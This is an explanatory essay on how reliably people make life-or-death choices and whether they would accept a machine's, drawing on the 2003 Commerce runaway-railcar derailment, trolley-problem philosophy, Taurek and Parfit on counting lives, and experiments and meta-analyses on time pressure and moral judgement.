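# Life-or-death decisions: how reliably people make them, and whether people will accept a machine's

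## The two questions and the cases behind them

Some life-or-death decisions must be made in minutes or seconds, with poor information and no answer that everyone would call right. Drivers, doctors, soldiers and railway dispatchers face them at work. Engineers now build machines that make some of these decisions or advise the people who do. Philosophers have studied such decisions since the 1960s, largely through invented cases about runaway trams, and psychologists have put the same cases to tens of thousands of people.

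Real runaways are messier. On June 20, 2003, one Union Pacific Railroad crew was handing over 31 freight cars, most of them full of lumber, to another crew on a siding at Montclair, California. Nobody had set the handbrakes. When the second crew released the air brakes, the cars, which weighed 3,881 tons in total, began rolling towards Los Angeles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Railroad Accident Brief* covers the next 25 minutes almost minute by minute.

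At about 11:33 a.m. an engineer reached the dispatching office by emergency radio, after his cell phone call went to voice mail. The dispatchers did not know how many cars were loose. They expected the cars to slow and stop because they did not know that the main track ran mostly downhill. When a manager asked about sending an engine in pursuit, the chief dispatcher, who feared a collision, told him to wait.

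By 11:50 the chief dispatcher was choosing where the cars should go. A branch line would have taken them across two tracks that carried fast freight and passenger trains. A 93-car train carrying liquefied petroleum gas and chlorine residue stood on the No. 2 main track, and a switching crew was working on the No. 3 track. If the dispatchers did nothing, the cars would continue on the No. 1 track towards a passenger train that the managers believed to be about two miles beyond the City of Commerce. The remaining option was House Track No. 4, an empty side track in Commerce with a 15 mph limit on its turnout. The managers knew that the cars would probably derail there, but the chief dispatcher said, "We're gonna go into Track 4, there's no place else to go."

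The cars had reached a calculated 95 mph by the time they got to Commerce. Twenty-eight of them derailed at 11:58, and some ran into the neighbourhood beside the line, where they destroyed three homes and damaged five. Thirteen people had minor injuries, and nobody died.

How reliably do people make decisions like this one? And if a computer in the dispatching office had set the switch, would the families beside the track have accepted its decision? Reliability here means how often a way of deciding gives the correct answer. Acceptance means approving of a decision, or at least going along with it.

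### Switch and Footbridge

Philosophers had been discussing a simpler runaway case for 36 years. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram that he can steer but not stop. The line ahead divides, with five workmen on one branch and one on the other, and he will kill whoever is on the branch he takes. She compared him with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless he produces a culprit for some crime. He can do so only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one workman and are appalled at the idea of the judge having the innocent man executed.

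One explanation was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm he may not aim at. Foot preferred to distinguish negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, from positive duties to give aid, and argued that the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge could bring aid only by injuring someone, and he may not do that.

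The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, found the weakness in Foot's principle. In 1976 she replaced the driver with a passenger, who can turn the trolley or leave it alone after the driver dies of shock (the passage is reproduced in the course notes *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases*). Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander standing next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so on Foot's principle he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought it plain that he may throw it. She and everybody she asked also thought it plain that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs.

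One possible difference between the bystander and the surgeon is that only the surgeon uses his victim. Thomson tested this idea by supposing that the one person vanished just before the agent acted, in which case only the bystander could still save the five. She then changed the trolley case so that the side track loops back to the five, and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs him too. Thomson still thought the bystander may turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference, so the test failed.

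Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays, that the case most people now contrast with the bystander's came from Thomson's 1976 paper. In it, a very large person stands above the track, and his body would stop the trolley. Psychologists call the bystander's case Switch and this one Footbridge. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put versions of both to 70,000 people in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In their Switch, a man beside the tracks sees an empty boxcar rolling towards five people and can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. In their Footbridge, he is too light to stop the boxcar himself and can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path. The two cases differ in at least two ways. The death in Footbridge is the means of saving the five, while in Switch it is a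 side effect. Footbridge also requires the man to physically push his victim.

Studies usually find that most people would divert the boxcar and most would not push. These data show no majority against pushing. Averaged over countries, 81% of participants chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in a version of Thomson's loop and 51% in Footbridge. The sample may partly explain the difference. Participants were visitors to a website, and of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations find pushing more acceptable than older ones did.

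The order of the cases is much more reliable than the percentages. It held in all 42 countries, and *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a separate study by Bago and colleagues in which support for the sacrifice was higher in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries tested. Awad and colleagues infer that the order comes from basic features of human thinking, though *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. Professional philosophers disagree even about Switch. In the 2020 survey on PhilPeople, 66.2% accepted or leaned towards switching and 11.88% accepted or leaned towards not switching, compared with 68.21% and 7.63% in 2009.

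Switch and Footbridge are both sacrificial dilemmas, which are choices between letting several people come to harm and preventing it by harming fewer. The consequentialist choice is the option that leaves the fewest people harmed, which here means diverting the boxcar or pushing. The deontological choice is the option that respects a rule or a right, such as the right not to be killed, even if more people die. These labels describe choices rather than people. Foot's driver makes the consequentialist choice, for example, but Foot defended it entirely in terms of duties. Guy Kahane and Jim Everett, in Lillehammer's collection, complain that many answers psychologists classify as "utilitarian" (the most common form of consequentialism) are only loosely connected to what philosophers mean by the word. The dual-process model holds that the two choices come from two kinds of thinking, one slow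 and one fast, but whether they do is a separate, empirical question.

### Facts, time and moral reasons

The dispatchers in San Bernardino were short of facts and time, and all their options put innocent people at risk. A person can handle any one of these difficulties badly without handling the others badly, though discussions of emergencies often treat them as one.

In its first ten minutes, the dispatching office made a factual mistake. The dispatchers did not yet face a moral conflict, and they had time to look up the gradient of the line, but nobody had it to hand. Union Pacific addressed the mistake directly by drawing up a chart of the grades and putting a copy on every dispatcher's desk.

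The trainman at Montclair saw the cars move, knew that somebody had to climb aboard and set the handbrakes, and had no moral reason to hesitate. He ran after the cars, but they outran him before he had time to climb aboard.

Thomson's surgeon has the facts and the time he needs. His transplants always succeed, the blood types match, and he can ask the young man, who says no. If he operates anyway, his mistake is to give the wrong weight to one of two real moral reasons, the five lives he could save and the young man's right to his own body. He has not misjudged the medicine or panicked.

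Each difficulty can make another worse. Bridges (2003) reported for the Associated Press that a railroad spokesman called the diversion a split-second decision. But according to the NTSB, about 17 minutes passed between the engineer's radio call and the choice of track. The office spent a good part of that time waiting for the cars to stop, without knowing whether they would, and so had less time left to decide.

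Trolley cases are designed to remove the first two difficulties, so that only the moral conflict is left. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold and cling to the side of the tunnel. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, whose argument Lillehammer discusses, complains more broadly that moral philosophy has come to rely too much on schematic cases with fixed outcomes. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reply in the same collection that putting an innocent person at risk is itself a kind of harm, which the person has some right against, so the old distinctions can be extended to uncertain cases. Perhaps they can, but a dispatcher may not know the facts that trolley cases supply. The passenger train that made the No. 1 track look so dangerous turned out to be 13 miles from Commerce. A survey answer about Switch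 is therefore evidence of how someone weighs five lives against one when all the facts are given, but very weak evidence of how well the same person would do as a dispatcher.

### Correct, convincing and legitimate

A decision is correct if it is the right answer to the problem, though philosophers disagree about what makes an answer right. It is convincing if people come to accept it once they learn of it and the reasons for it. It is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it, so that others should respect it even when they disagree.

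It is unclear whether Track 4 was the correct choice. Nobody died, and the alternatives included a train carrying liquefied gas, but four of the cars ended up among the houses and with slightly worse luck would have killed someone. It is also unclear what the railroad expected. Its litigation manager told the Associated Press two days later that nobody had believed the cars would derail where they did, and that the railroad had expected them to derail four miles further on. According to the NTSB, the managers foresaw a derailment at the turnout and preferred that spot because four tracks side by side gave the cars a wide strip of railroad land to fall on. The NTSB's account deserves more weight because it comes from a full investigation, though it too depends partly on what railroad employees said afterwards.

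Luis Vasquez, whose family lost both of the houses it lived in, did not accept the dispatchers' decision. "It may have been right for them, but not for me," he told Bridges.

Legitimacy is a separate question. The chief dispatcher was in charge of the switches and the general superintendent agreed to the plan, so within the company the right person decided. But nobody in Commerce had a say or was warned. The railroad claimed it had alerted emergency authorities about 20 minutes before the derailment, but city officials said nobody had alerted them, and the NTSB found that the supervisors had not notified local authorities. Much of Vasquez's anger was about the lack of warning, so a better choice of track would not have addressed it.

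The chief dispatcher's earlier order to wait for the cars to stop had the opposite problem. He had the authority to give it, and his colleagues shared the belief behind it, but the belief was false and the order was wrong.

Thomson's bystander case raises the opposite doubt, because one can be sure that one death is better than five and still wonder what entitles a passer-by to cause it. Thomson noted that the trolley company has made the driver responsible for people's safety, while the bystander is a private person who just happens to be there. In 1985 she held that the bystander may throw the switch anyway. She later changed her mind, but William FitzPatrick, in Lillehammer's collection, argues that she should have kept her first view.

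### Why the two questions belong together

A machine that might replace or advise people should be measured against how well those people decide. Suppose a machine picks the wrong track in one emergency out of ten. That is a poor record if trained dispatchers make the wrong choice once in fifty emergencies, but a very good one if they do so once in three. We need to know the human error rate to judge whether resistance to the machine is prudent or prejudiced.

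People's opinions are also the usual source of the values that designers give to machines, because no instrument can measure how many lives a right is worth. The 70,000 answers that Awad and colleagues analysed came from the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to explore the ethics of self-driving cars, which also offered the classic trolley cases. If answers like these are unstable, the decisions of a machine that follows them will be too. The answers also vary by country. Support for the sacrifice was higher where people can easily find new friends and partners (the correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which does them more harm where lost friends are hard to replace. If they are right, a car designed to follow survey answers would partly reflect what people find it safe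 to say, or even to think, in company.

The same few settings recur in this field. A self-driving car that can no longer avoid a collision may have to steer towards some people and away from others. Medical staff use triage to prioritise patients when they cannot treat everyone at once, as in Foot's example of a scarce drug that could save either one patient who needs a massive dose or five who each need a fifth of it. Doctors and relatives decide whether to withdraw life support, often when the patient can no longer tell them what he or she would want. A commander planning a military strike to kill some people must decide how many other deaths to accept.

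## What would make a decision correct

Measuring how often dispatchers, doctors or machines choose correctly requires a standard for what counts as correct. Suppose a rescuer can either save one trapped man for certain or spend the same time trying to free five other people. The attempt has a 0.3 chance of saving all five, and if it fails, all six die. The rescuer could apply at least four standards, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

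### Four standards and one rescue

The simplest standard is that the correct decision is the one with the best actual outcome. By this standard, the rescuer should try for the five if the attempt will succeed and save the one man if it will fail. Nobody can follow that advice, because the rescuer learns whether the attempt would succeed only afterwards. The standard is also misleading, because it can favor a rescuer who saves fewer people. Over 100 such emergencies, a rescuer who always saves the one man will make the better choice in about 70 and save 100 people. A rescuer who always tries for the five will make the better choice in only about 30 but save about 150 people.

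The standard of the best expected outcome avoids this problem because it judges each option by how well it does on average, given the evidence available at the time. The expected number of people saved is the number who would live if the option succeeded, multiplied by its chance of success. This is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for the attempt and 1 × 1 = 1 for the certain rescue. By this standard the attempt is correct, even though it will probably save nobody.

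This ranking depends on the probability of success, p. The attempt saves 5p people on average, which is more than one only when p is above 0.2. Suppose the rescuer believes that p is 0.3 when the evidence supports 0.15. He will try for the five and save 0.75 people on average, when he could have saved one for certain. He may weigh lives correctly and still choose wrongly because he has misjudged the probability.

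Whether a decision was correct also depends on whether "available" information means what people knew or what they could have found out. Waiting for the runaway cars to stop made sense given what the dispatchers in San Bernardino knew, but not given the gradients they could have looked up.

A third standard is whether the decision follows a principle, and the answer depends on which principle is used. A rule against abandoning anyone who can certainly be helped favours the one man, while a rule to go first to the largest group favours the five. The rule against killing, which many people apply in Footbridge, does not settle this case, because the rescuer kills nobody either way.

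Finally, a decision might be correct if the person who made it could justify it to everyone it affects. If the rescuer tries for the five, the one man can complain that he lost a certain rescue so that each of five strangers could have a 30% chance. If the rescuer saves him instead, none of the five individually has as strong a complaint. But if all six had chosen a rule beforehand, without knowing who would be trapped where, they would all have had reason to prefer trying for the five. That rule would give each of them a 25% chance of survival, whereas saving the one man would give each a one-in-six chance, or about 17%. The break-even probability is again 0.2. Justifiability can therefore favour either option, depending on whether people have to accept the reasons before or after they know their places.

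People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out when they judge it. Philosophers call it moral luck when the judgement a person seems to deserve depends on something outside their control. For example, two rescuers might make the same attempt on the same evidence, but one saves five people and the other leaves a man behind.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under a car at a crossroads and dies. The driver, Bill, had the right of way, was within the speed limit and could not have seen the boy coming. He did nothing wrong, but he feels something very like guilt, and it is hard to imagine him calmly saying he owes the parents no apology.

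Bill's feelings make sense, but they are no evidence that he drove badly. The outcome of a single emergency likewise reflects luck as well as judgement. Over several hundred similar emergencies, the luck would mostly average out, and the number of people saved would be good evidence of how well the rescuers had judged the odds.

### Whether the numbers count

The expected-lives calculation assumes that five deaths are worse than one. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied this. He considered Foot's case of the scarce drug, which can save either one patient or five others. If he had no special duty to any of the six, Taurek would flip a coin, so that everyone had an equal chance of living. He would do the same if the drug could save fifty others instead of five.

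Taurek calls the one patient David and first supposes that David owns the drug. David may surely take it himself. If the five told him that their deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?", since his own death is worse for him. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, a third party who owns the drug and has no special obligations may also take David's side and save him.

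Taurek also argues from friendship. Many people think it permissible to save a friend rather than five strangers. But if the five had a contract for the drug, friendship with someone else would not alone release the owner from the duty to give it to them. Taurek concludes that without a contract, the owner has no such duty to the five.

These arguments rest on Taurek's view that different people's losses do not add up. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would rescue the five in one room rather than the one in another, since five are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose, and none of the five loses more because four others die as well. Similarly, he says, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

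In *Innumerate Ethics*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) thought that most of this rested on a missed distinction. David's permission to favour himself is agent-relative: he has it because the life at stake is his own. It does not pass to a bystander who would lose nothing either way. Parfit tested the point on a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Perhaps a man may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life, but it hardly follows that a third party may save one stranger's arm and let the other stranger die. Taurek had accepted even this conclusion, which makes his argument much harder to accept. Parfit treated friendship similarly. Merely preferring David would not excuse a rescuer from saving the five, but the serious harm the rescuer himself would suffer by losing someone he loves might.

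Parfit also thought that suffering could be added up across people. He argued that a person can decide that fifty headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty, though nobody feels all of it. Taurek had said that counting people fails to show equal concern for each of them. Parfit replied that equal concern is the reason for counting: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

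Parfit's argument about permissions and sums is more convincing than Taurek's, but he did not dismiss the coin toss. He granted that there is some reason to give David a chance and that David's bad luck is in a way unfair. He thought that five lives outweigh that unfairness and that a coin toss would only move the bad luck to somebody else. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a position between Parfit's and Taurek's, on which numbers count but the fairness of a coin toss can sometimes matter more, as when one group has 1,000,000 people and the other 1,000,001. Other critics reject Taurek's view more directly. Sanders (1988) argues in *Why the numbers should sometimes count* that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive. Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices.

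Equal chances are also awkward to arrange when one of the options is risky. In the rescue example, a fair coin would give the one man a 50% chance of living and each of the five only 15%. To give all six the same chance, about 23%, the rescuer would need a lottery that picked the one man three times in thirteen.

The two philosophers agree more about public emergencies than private ones. Taurek imagines a Coast Guard captain who must choose between rescuing a large crowd at one end of a volcanic island and a handful of people at the other. He admits that the captain may have a duty to save the crowd, but he derives it from a policy that the people who share the ship could have agreed to in advance. Since nobody knew then where they would be, saving the larger group would give each of them the best chance of being rescued.

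The agreement no longer holds if the islanders already know who lives in the south. This is a serious limit in practice, because people often know roughly how much risk they face. The families in Commerce lived beside a railway line long before any cars ran away on it, so a policy of diverting runaway cars onto the nearest empty side track would have protected them less than everyone else.

### Whether every dilemma has a right answer

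Taurek and Parfit both think the owner of the drug has a permissible option. Other philosophers believe a person can face a genuine dilemma, in which he ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp orders a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Patricia Greenspan (1983) discusses a plainer case from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients who need him equally and can save only one. The doctor could know every fact about both patients and still have a duty to each.

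Most people would say that a promise to meet a friend no longer binds you when someone is drowning. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes an "all-things-considered" theory, in which the stronger reason alone determines what a person is required to do. In *Problems of the Self*, a collection that includes his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", the British philosopher Bernard Williams objected that this theory left something out.

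Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief, in that a person may go on regretting what he did not choose. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs cannot both be true has a reason to give one up, and he no longer holds it once he has decided it is false. But a man who breaks a promise while acting for the best may reasonably regret it and try to make it up to the other person. What is left over is called the moral remainder. In the worst cases, like that of the Greek king Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that his army could sail to Troy, Williams doubted that there was a better choice.

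The idea runs into a logical difficulty. Suppose that I ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. If two separate duties add up to a duty to do both (Williams calls this the agglomeration principle), then I ought to do both. But if "ought" implies "can", it is false that I ought to do both, which is a contradiction. Williams avoided it by rejecting agglomeration. He pointed out that a man may want to marry Susan and also want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and "ought" might work in the same way.

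That reply is not enough, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out another derivation that does not use agglomeration. If doing B rules out doing A, then a duty to do B seems to bring with it a duty not to do A. In a dilemma there is also a duty to do A, so the same act is both required and forbidden. To keep genuine dilemmas, a philosopher has to reject either this inference or the principle that no act can be both.

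Marcus argued in 1980 that the rules behind a dilemma can still be consistent. She called a set of rules consistent if, in some possible world, people could obey all of them in every circumstance. A defence lawyer, for example, must keep her clients' secrets and must also tell the court about perjury. In a world where clients never lied under oath, she could always do both. A clash between the rules therefore does not prove that either is mistaken. However, this kind of consistency does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied, and rules for emergencies could meet Marcus's definition and still leave a rescuer with two incompatible instructions.

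Foot, whose tram driver opened the discussion, argued against both Marcus and Williams in *Moral Dilemmas Revisited* (2002) that feeling guilty after a terrible choice does not show that the person did wrong. Two of the encyclopedia's examples support her. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic, because the soldier would otherwise die, can bitterly regret the pain without having done anything wrong. Bill's guilt about the sledding accident is also understandable, though he breached no duty. Williams himself later described what a blameless driver feels as "agent-regret". Allyn Fives (2024) makes the related objection that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

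Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist can also say that Sophie's duty was to save one child or the other, and that she fulfilled it whichever she chose. Likewise, *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) denies that choosing among equally needy people is a genuine dilemma if none of them has a particular claim to be helped. Marcus's doctor is a harder case, because his patients may well have such a claim.

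Foot's objection seems to defeat the argument from guilt, but it does not show that every conflict has a single best answer, which remains unsettled. The answer affects how an assessor should judge a decision. If one of Sophie's choices was better and she could not tell which, she may have made a mistake. If the two were equally good, she could go wrong only by refusing to choose and losing both children. If either choice would have wronged a child, as Marcus's view implies, then no decision-maker, however wise, could have a perfect record in such cases.

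### Judging without an answer key

Reliability means something different under each standard. Judged by actual outcomes, the cautious rescuer is right 70% of the time and the bold one 30%. Judged by expected outcomes, the bold rescuer is right every time, provided that the chance really is 0.3 and that the number of people saved matters. An assessor who goes by a principle can count how often people follow it, but the count is useful only to the extent that the principle is sound. Under the justifiability standard, the assessor would need to know which complaints are fair, which a survey of who complained would not establish. For Taurek, the assessor should check whether the rescuer gave everyone an equal chance, regardless of who lived.

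Nobody can independently check which of these standards is right, because any test of a moral judgement relies on another moral judgement, which somebody could dispute in turn. An examiner can check a dispatcher's guess about a gradient by measuring the line, and a pathologist can check a diagnosis under a microscope, but there is no comparable way to check whether five lives outweigh one man's claim not to be abandoned.

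A moral realist holds that there is still a correct answer, one that does not depend on what anybody thinks. Williams treated the moral remainder as evidence against this view, since a false belief leaves nothing behind when someone gives it up. Foot replied that clashing obligations are no more of a problem for realism than clashing social engagements are. That seems right, since a woman who has accepted two dinner invitations for the same evening really does have two engagements, and the clash does not make either of them a matter of opinion. But even if realism is true, we could check how often intuition gets the moral facts right only if we had a way of knowing them that did not depend on intuition. Realists usually begin with the judgements they are surest of and try to make the rest fit. This is sensible, but it cannot reveal a mistake in those first judgements if all the others fit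 with it.

For a constructivist, the correct answer is the one that people would reach by the right kind of reasoning or agreement. The agreement among the owners of Taurek's rescue ship is a possible example, though he did not offer it as a general theory of morality. Constructivism looks easier to test, because researchers could in principle assemble people, set the conditions and record what they agree on, but somebody has to choose those conditions. In the rescue example, the six people would agree to try for the five if they did not know who was the one and who was among the five, but the one man would object if he knew. Whether to tell them is itself a moral question, so the constructivist still has no known correct answer to check the choice of procedure against.

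A person's reliability can sometimes be tested without knowing the correct answers. If a problem has exactly one right answer and a person gives two different answers to it, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose someone answers pairs of questions that describe the same problem in different words, and the two answers conflict in 40% of the pairs. Then at least 20% of all the answers are wrong, so the person's reliability is at most 80%. How often people actually contradict themselves this way is an empirical question. When options are tied, conflicting answers don't show that either is wrong. A rescuer who follows Taurek and flips a coin can save different people on different days without making a mistake.

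An assessor can also catch errors of fact, such as a belief that p is 0.3 when the evidence supports 0.15. A few choices are wrong by any sensible standard, such as letting the drug expire while all six patients die.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence. Two people can each be perfectly consistent, one always pushing the man in Footbridge and the other never doing so, but if the case has one right answter, one of them is wrong every time. Agreement among a large majority doesn't establish the right answer either, because people with the same upbringing, or even all humans, may share a mistake. Tests of this kind also wouldn't detect a person or machine that got every probability right and never gave conflicting answers, but put the wrong weight on a life in every decision.

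## What time pressure does to moral choice

In more than a hundred experiments, hurrying or distracting people has, on average, changed very few of their answers to moral dilemmas. If people weigh lives differently in a hurry, a survey that gives them plenty of time will not show how they choose in an emergency. The best-known theory of moral judgement, the dual-process model, predicts such a difference. Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, proposed it with several colleagues in 2001. It holds that fast, intuitive thinking favours deontological choices and slow, effortful thinking favours consequentialist ones, so hurried people should be less willing to sacrifice one person for several.

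### Greene's model

Greene's model starts by explaining why more people would divert the boxcar in Switch than push the man in Footbridge. On his account, imagining pushing a man off a bridge triggers a quick emotional reaction that favours refusing. Counting the lives on each side is slower and takes attention. To conclude that he should push, a person has to do the counting and then overrule that reaction. Imagining diverting a boxcar from a distance triggers little or no such reaction, so he has little to overrule when the count favours diverting it.

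Greene called cases like Footbridge personal dilemmas, meaning that the agent does serious bodily harm to a particular person and does more than deflect an existing threat. Switch is impersonal because the agent only diverts a boxcar that was already rolling towards somebody.

Overruling an alarm takes time, so Suter and Hertwig (2011) reasoned in *Time and moral judgment* that people without that time should refuse more often in personal dilemmas. Their answers in impersonal dilemmas should stay about the same, because there is little to overrule. A rise in refusals in Switch alone would not fit the model, and a rise in the number of people willing to push would count against it.

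Greene's early evidence was indirect. In a 2004 brain-scanning study, he and his colleagues saw more activity in regions associated with cognitive control before consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas. This fits the model, but a scan cannot show whether the same person would have answered differently with less time. In 2008 they had 82 people judge dilemmas, some of them while also watching for particular digits on a screen. The extra task slowed consequentialist answers by about three-quarters of a second and did not slow deontological ones. But it did not make consequentialist answers rarer, although the model had predicted that it would.

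### Eight seconds or three minutes

Suter and Hertwig directly varied how long people had to decide. They gave ten short dilemmas to 67 psychology students at the University of Basel, who had up to 35 seconds to read each one and took about 27 on average. The students then had to say, on a new screen, whether the proposed action was morally right. Half had eight seconds to answer, with a countdown above the question, and the other half had to wait three minutes before they could answer.

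In three of the dilemmas, physically harming an innocent person was the means of saving the others, as in throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. The hurried students gave the deontological answer 52% of the time in these dilemmas, and the unhurried students 31%. In two personal dilemmas where the harm was only a side effect, the rates were 21% for the hurried students and 26% for the unhurried. In the five impersonal dilemmas, they were 42% and 35%. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant. A second experiment, with 80 students, had no fixed time limits. Suter and Hertwig told one group to answer quickly and intuitively and the other to deliberate for as long as they liked. In the three dilemmas where harm was the means, the first group gave the deontological answer 50% of the time and the second 32%.

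So far this is what Greene's model predicts. But Suter and Hertwig also distracted another 34 students for three minutes and then asked for their intuitive judgement. These students gave deontological answers 31% of the time, the same rate as the students who had deliberated for three minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the mind can overrule its first reaction unconsciously. If so, the change in answers comes from having more time rather than from conscious effort, and the model's claim about effortful thinking loses much of its support.

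Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone answered four dilemmas: Switch, Footbridge, a hospital case in which a watchman can redirect deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one, and a lifeboat case in which the passengers can stay afloat by throwing an injured person overboard. One group had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The percentages show how many people thought the sacrifice was morally right.

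| Dilemma | Answered within 35 seconds | Answered after 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The average difference was not statistically significant, but in Footbridge hurried people were significantly more willing to push, which is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

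Tinghög and colleagues also tested the effect of mental load on 311 people at Linköping University in Sweden. The first batch watched a seven-minute silent video of a woman in an interview, and half of them were told to ignore the words that appeared below her. In the second batch, half the participants had to keep a seven-digit number in mind while they judged the dilemmas, and the other half had an easy number such as 112. Across both batches, people under load approved of the sacrifice 46.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the rest. This time the difference was in the direction Greene predicted, but again it was not significant. Approval changed significantly in only one dilemma, the one about the fumes, which is impersonal and so should have changed little.

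The 35-second limit may not have hurried people very much, but it had to cover reading as well as thinking. Someone who read at the pace of the Basel students would have had about eight seconds left, while someone in the delayed group might have spent most of the compulsory wait reading. The contrast in thinking time was therefore much weaker than eight seconds against three minutes. Tinghög and colleagues checked whether time pressure made people more intuitive by asking them to choose between two bowls of jellybeans. One held 100 beans, of which 9% were coloured, and the other held 10, of which 10% were coloured. A coloured bean won a prize. Under pressure, 33.8% chose the large bowl, which has more coloured beans but a lower chance of winning, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait. But that test had a seven-second limit, so it doesn't establish that 35 seconds was short enough.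 The main experiment provides better evidence, because people there took more risks with losses when they were under time pressure.

A weak time limit could explain why Tinghög and colleagues found no overall effect, but not why hurried people were ten percentage points more willing to push.

### Adding up the experiments

Experiments have produced conflicting results, so psychologists have combined them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. A meta-analysis published in 2024 covers 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in total. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. The p-value was 0.057, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

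*Intuitive deontology* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, draws on 731 effects from 139 studies and supports the model. The odds of a deontological answer were 1.18 times as high when people judged intuitively, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.26. rmrahal (2025), a psychologist who wrote the paper with Alina Fahrenwaldt, Jerome Olsen and Susann Fiedler, said "It's complicated" when announcing the result online.

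An odds ratio of 1.18 is a smaller effect than it may seem. If half of all people give the deontological answer when they have time to think, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by 1.18 gives odds of 1.18 to 1, so about 54% (1.18 divided by 2.18) would give that answer when hurried or distracted, a net change of about four people in a hundred.

The same conversion makes the two meta-analyses look much less opposed. An effect of 0.06 standard deviations corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.12, which would raise the 50% to about 53%. The 2024 interval runs from 50% to roughly 55%, and the 2025 interval from 52% to 56%. Only the 2025 result is significant, but the two estimates differ by just about a percentage point.

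Part of the remaining difference comes from which studies each review counted. The 2025 search found about twice as many studies, which narrows the interval. The 2024 meta-analysis had strict inclusion rules. It covered four ways of changing how people think: time limits, mental load, exhaustion or stress, and instructions or exercises that encourage either reflection or intuition. It also counted only judgements about what somebody should do, not answers about what participants would do themselves. For example, in the first study of *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) asked 261 people questions such as whether they would pull the lever. Only the paper's second and third studies appear in the 2024 list.

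Missing studies are a more serious worry. Researchers are less likely to submit an experiment that finds no effect, and journals are less likely to accept it. Among the published studies in the 2024 set, small ones that contradicted Greene were suspiciously rare. One standard correction, which estimates how many results are missing and fills them in, added 17 and lowered the average to −0.02. Another moved it to −0.11, which would mean that hurried people become slightly more consequentialist, though that method tends to over-correct. The unpublished results in the set averaged −0.05 and the peer-reviewed ones 0.08, but this comparison is rough because only 12 results were unpublished.

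These corrections lowered the estimate by 0.08 to 0.17. On the same scale, the 2025 result is about 0.09, so a bias of similar size in its studies would leave little or none of the effect. The 2025 search included unpublished work, which makes a large bias less likely, but it could not include experiments that their authors never wrote up. The true average is probably between zero and a few percentage points.

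The 2024 meta-analysis gives little sign that this small average hides a large effect in the cases Greene had in mind. The effect was 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas, and 0.05 in those that used only personal dilemmas on which people disagree, the kind Greene recommends for testing the model. It was 0.11, with an interval that just excludes zero, in studies that checked whether they had changed how people were thinking and found that they had. This is the best evidence for the model in the set, and it suggests that some experiments failed because they did not actually hurry people. But the effect averaged −0.09 in studies that combined several methods, which should have changed people's thinking the most.

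The results also varied much more than chance would explain. The effect was 0.15 among both students and Europeans and close to zero in other groups, a pattern that no version of the model predicts.

Even the larger experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the one in the 2025 meta-analysis, 0.09 standard deviations. Tinghög and colleagues calculated that theirs had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. They would have needed nearly 4,000 people to have the same chance of detecting 0.09, so their null result cannot rule out an effect that small. The Basel experiments had no realistic chance of detecting one, and small studies that do reach significance tend to overstate the effect.

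### Quick intuitions on both sides

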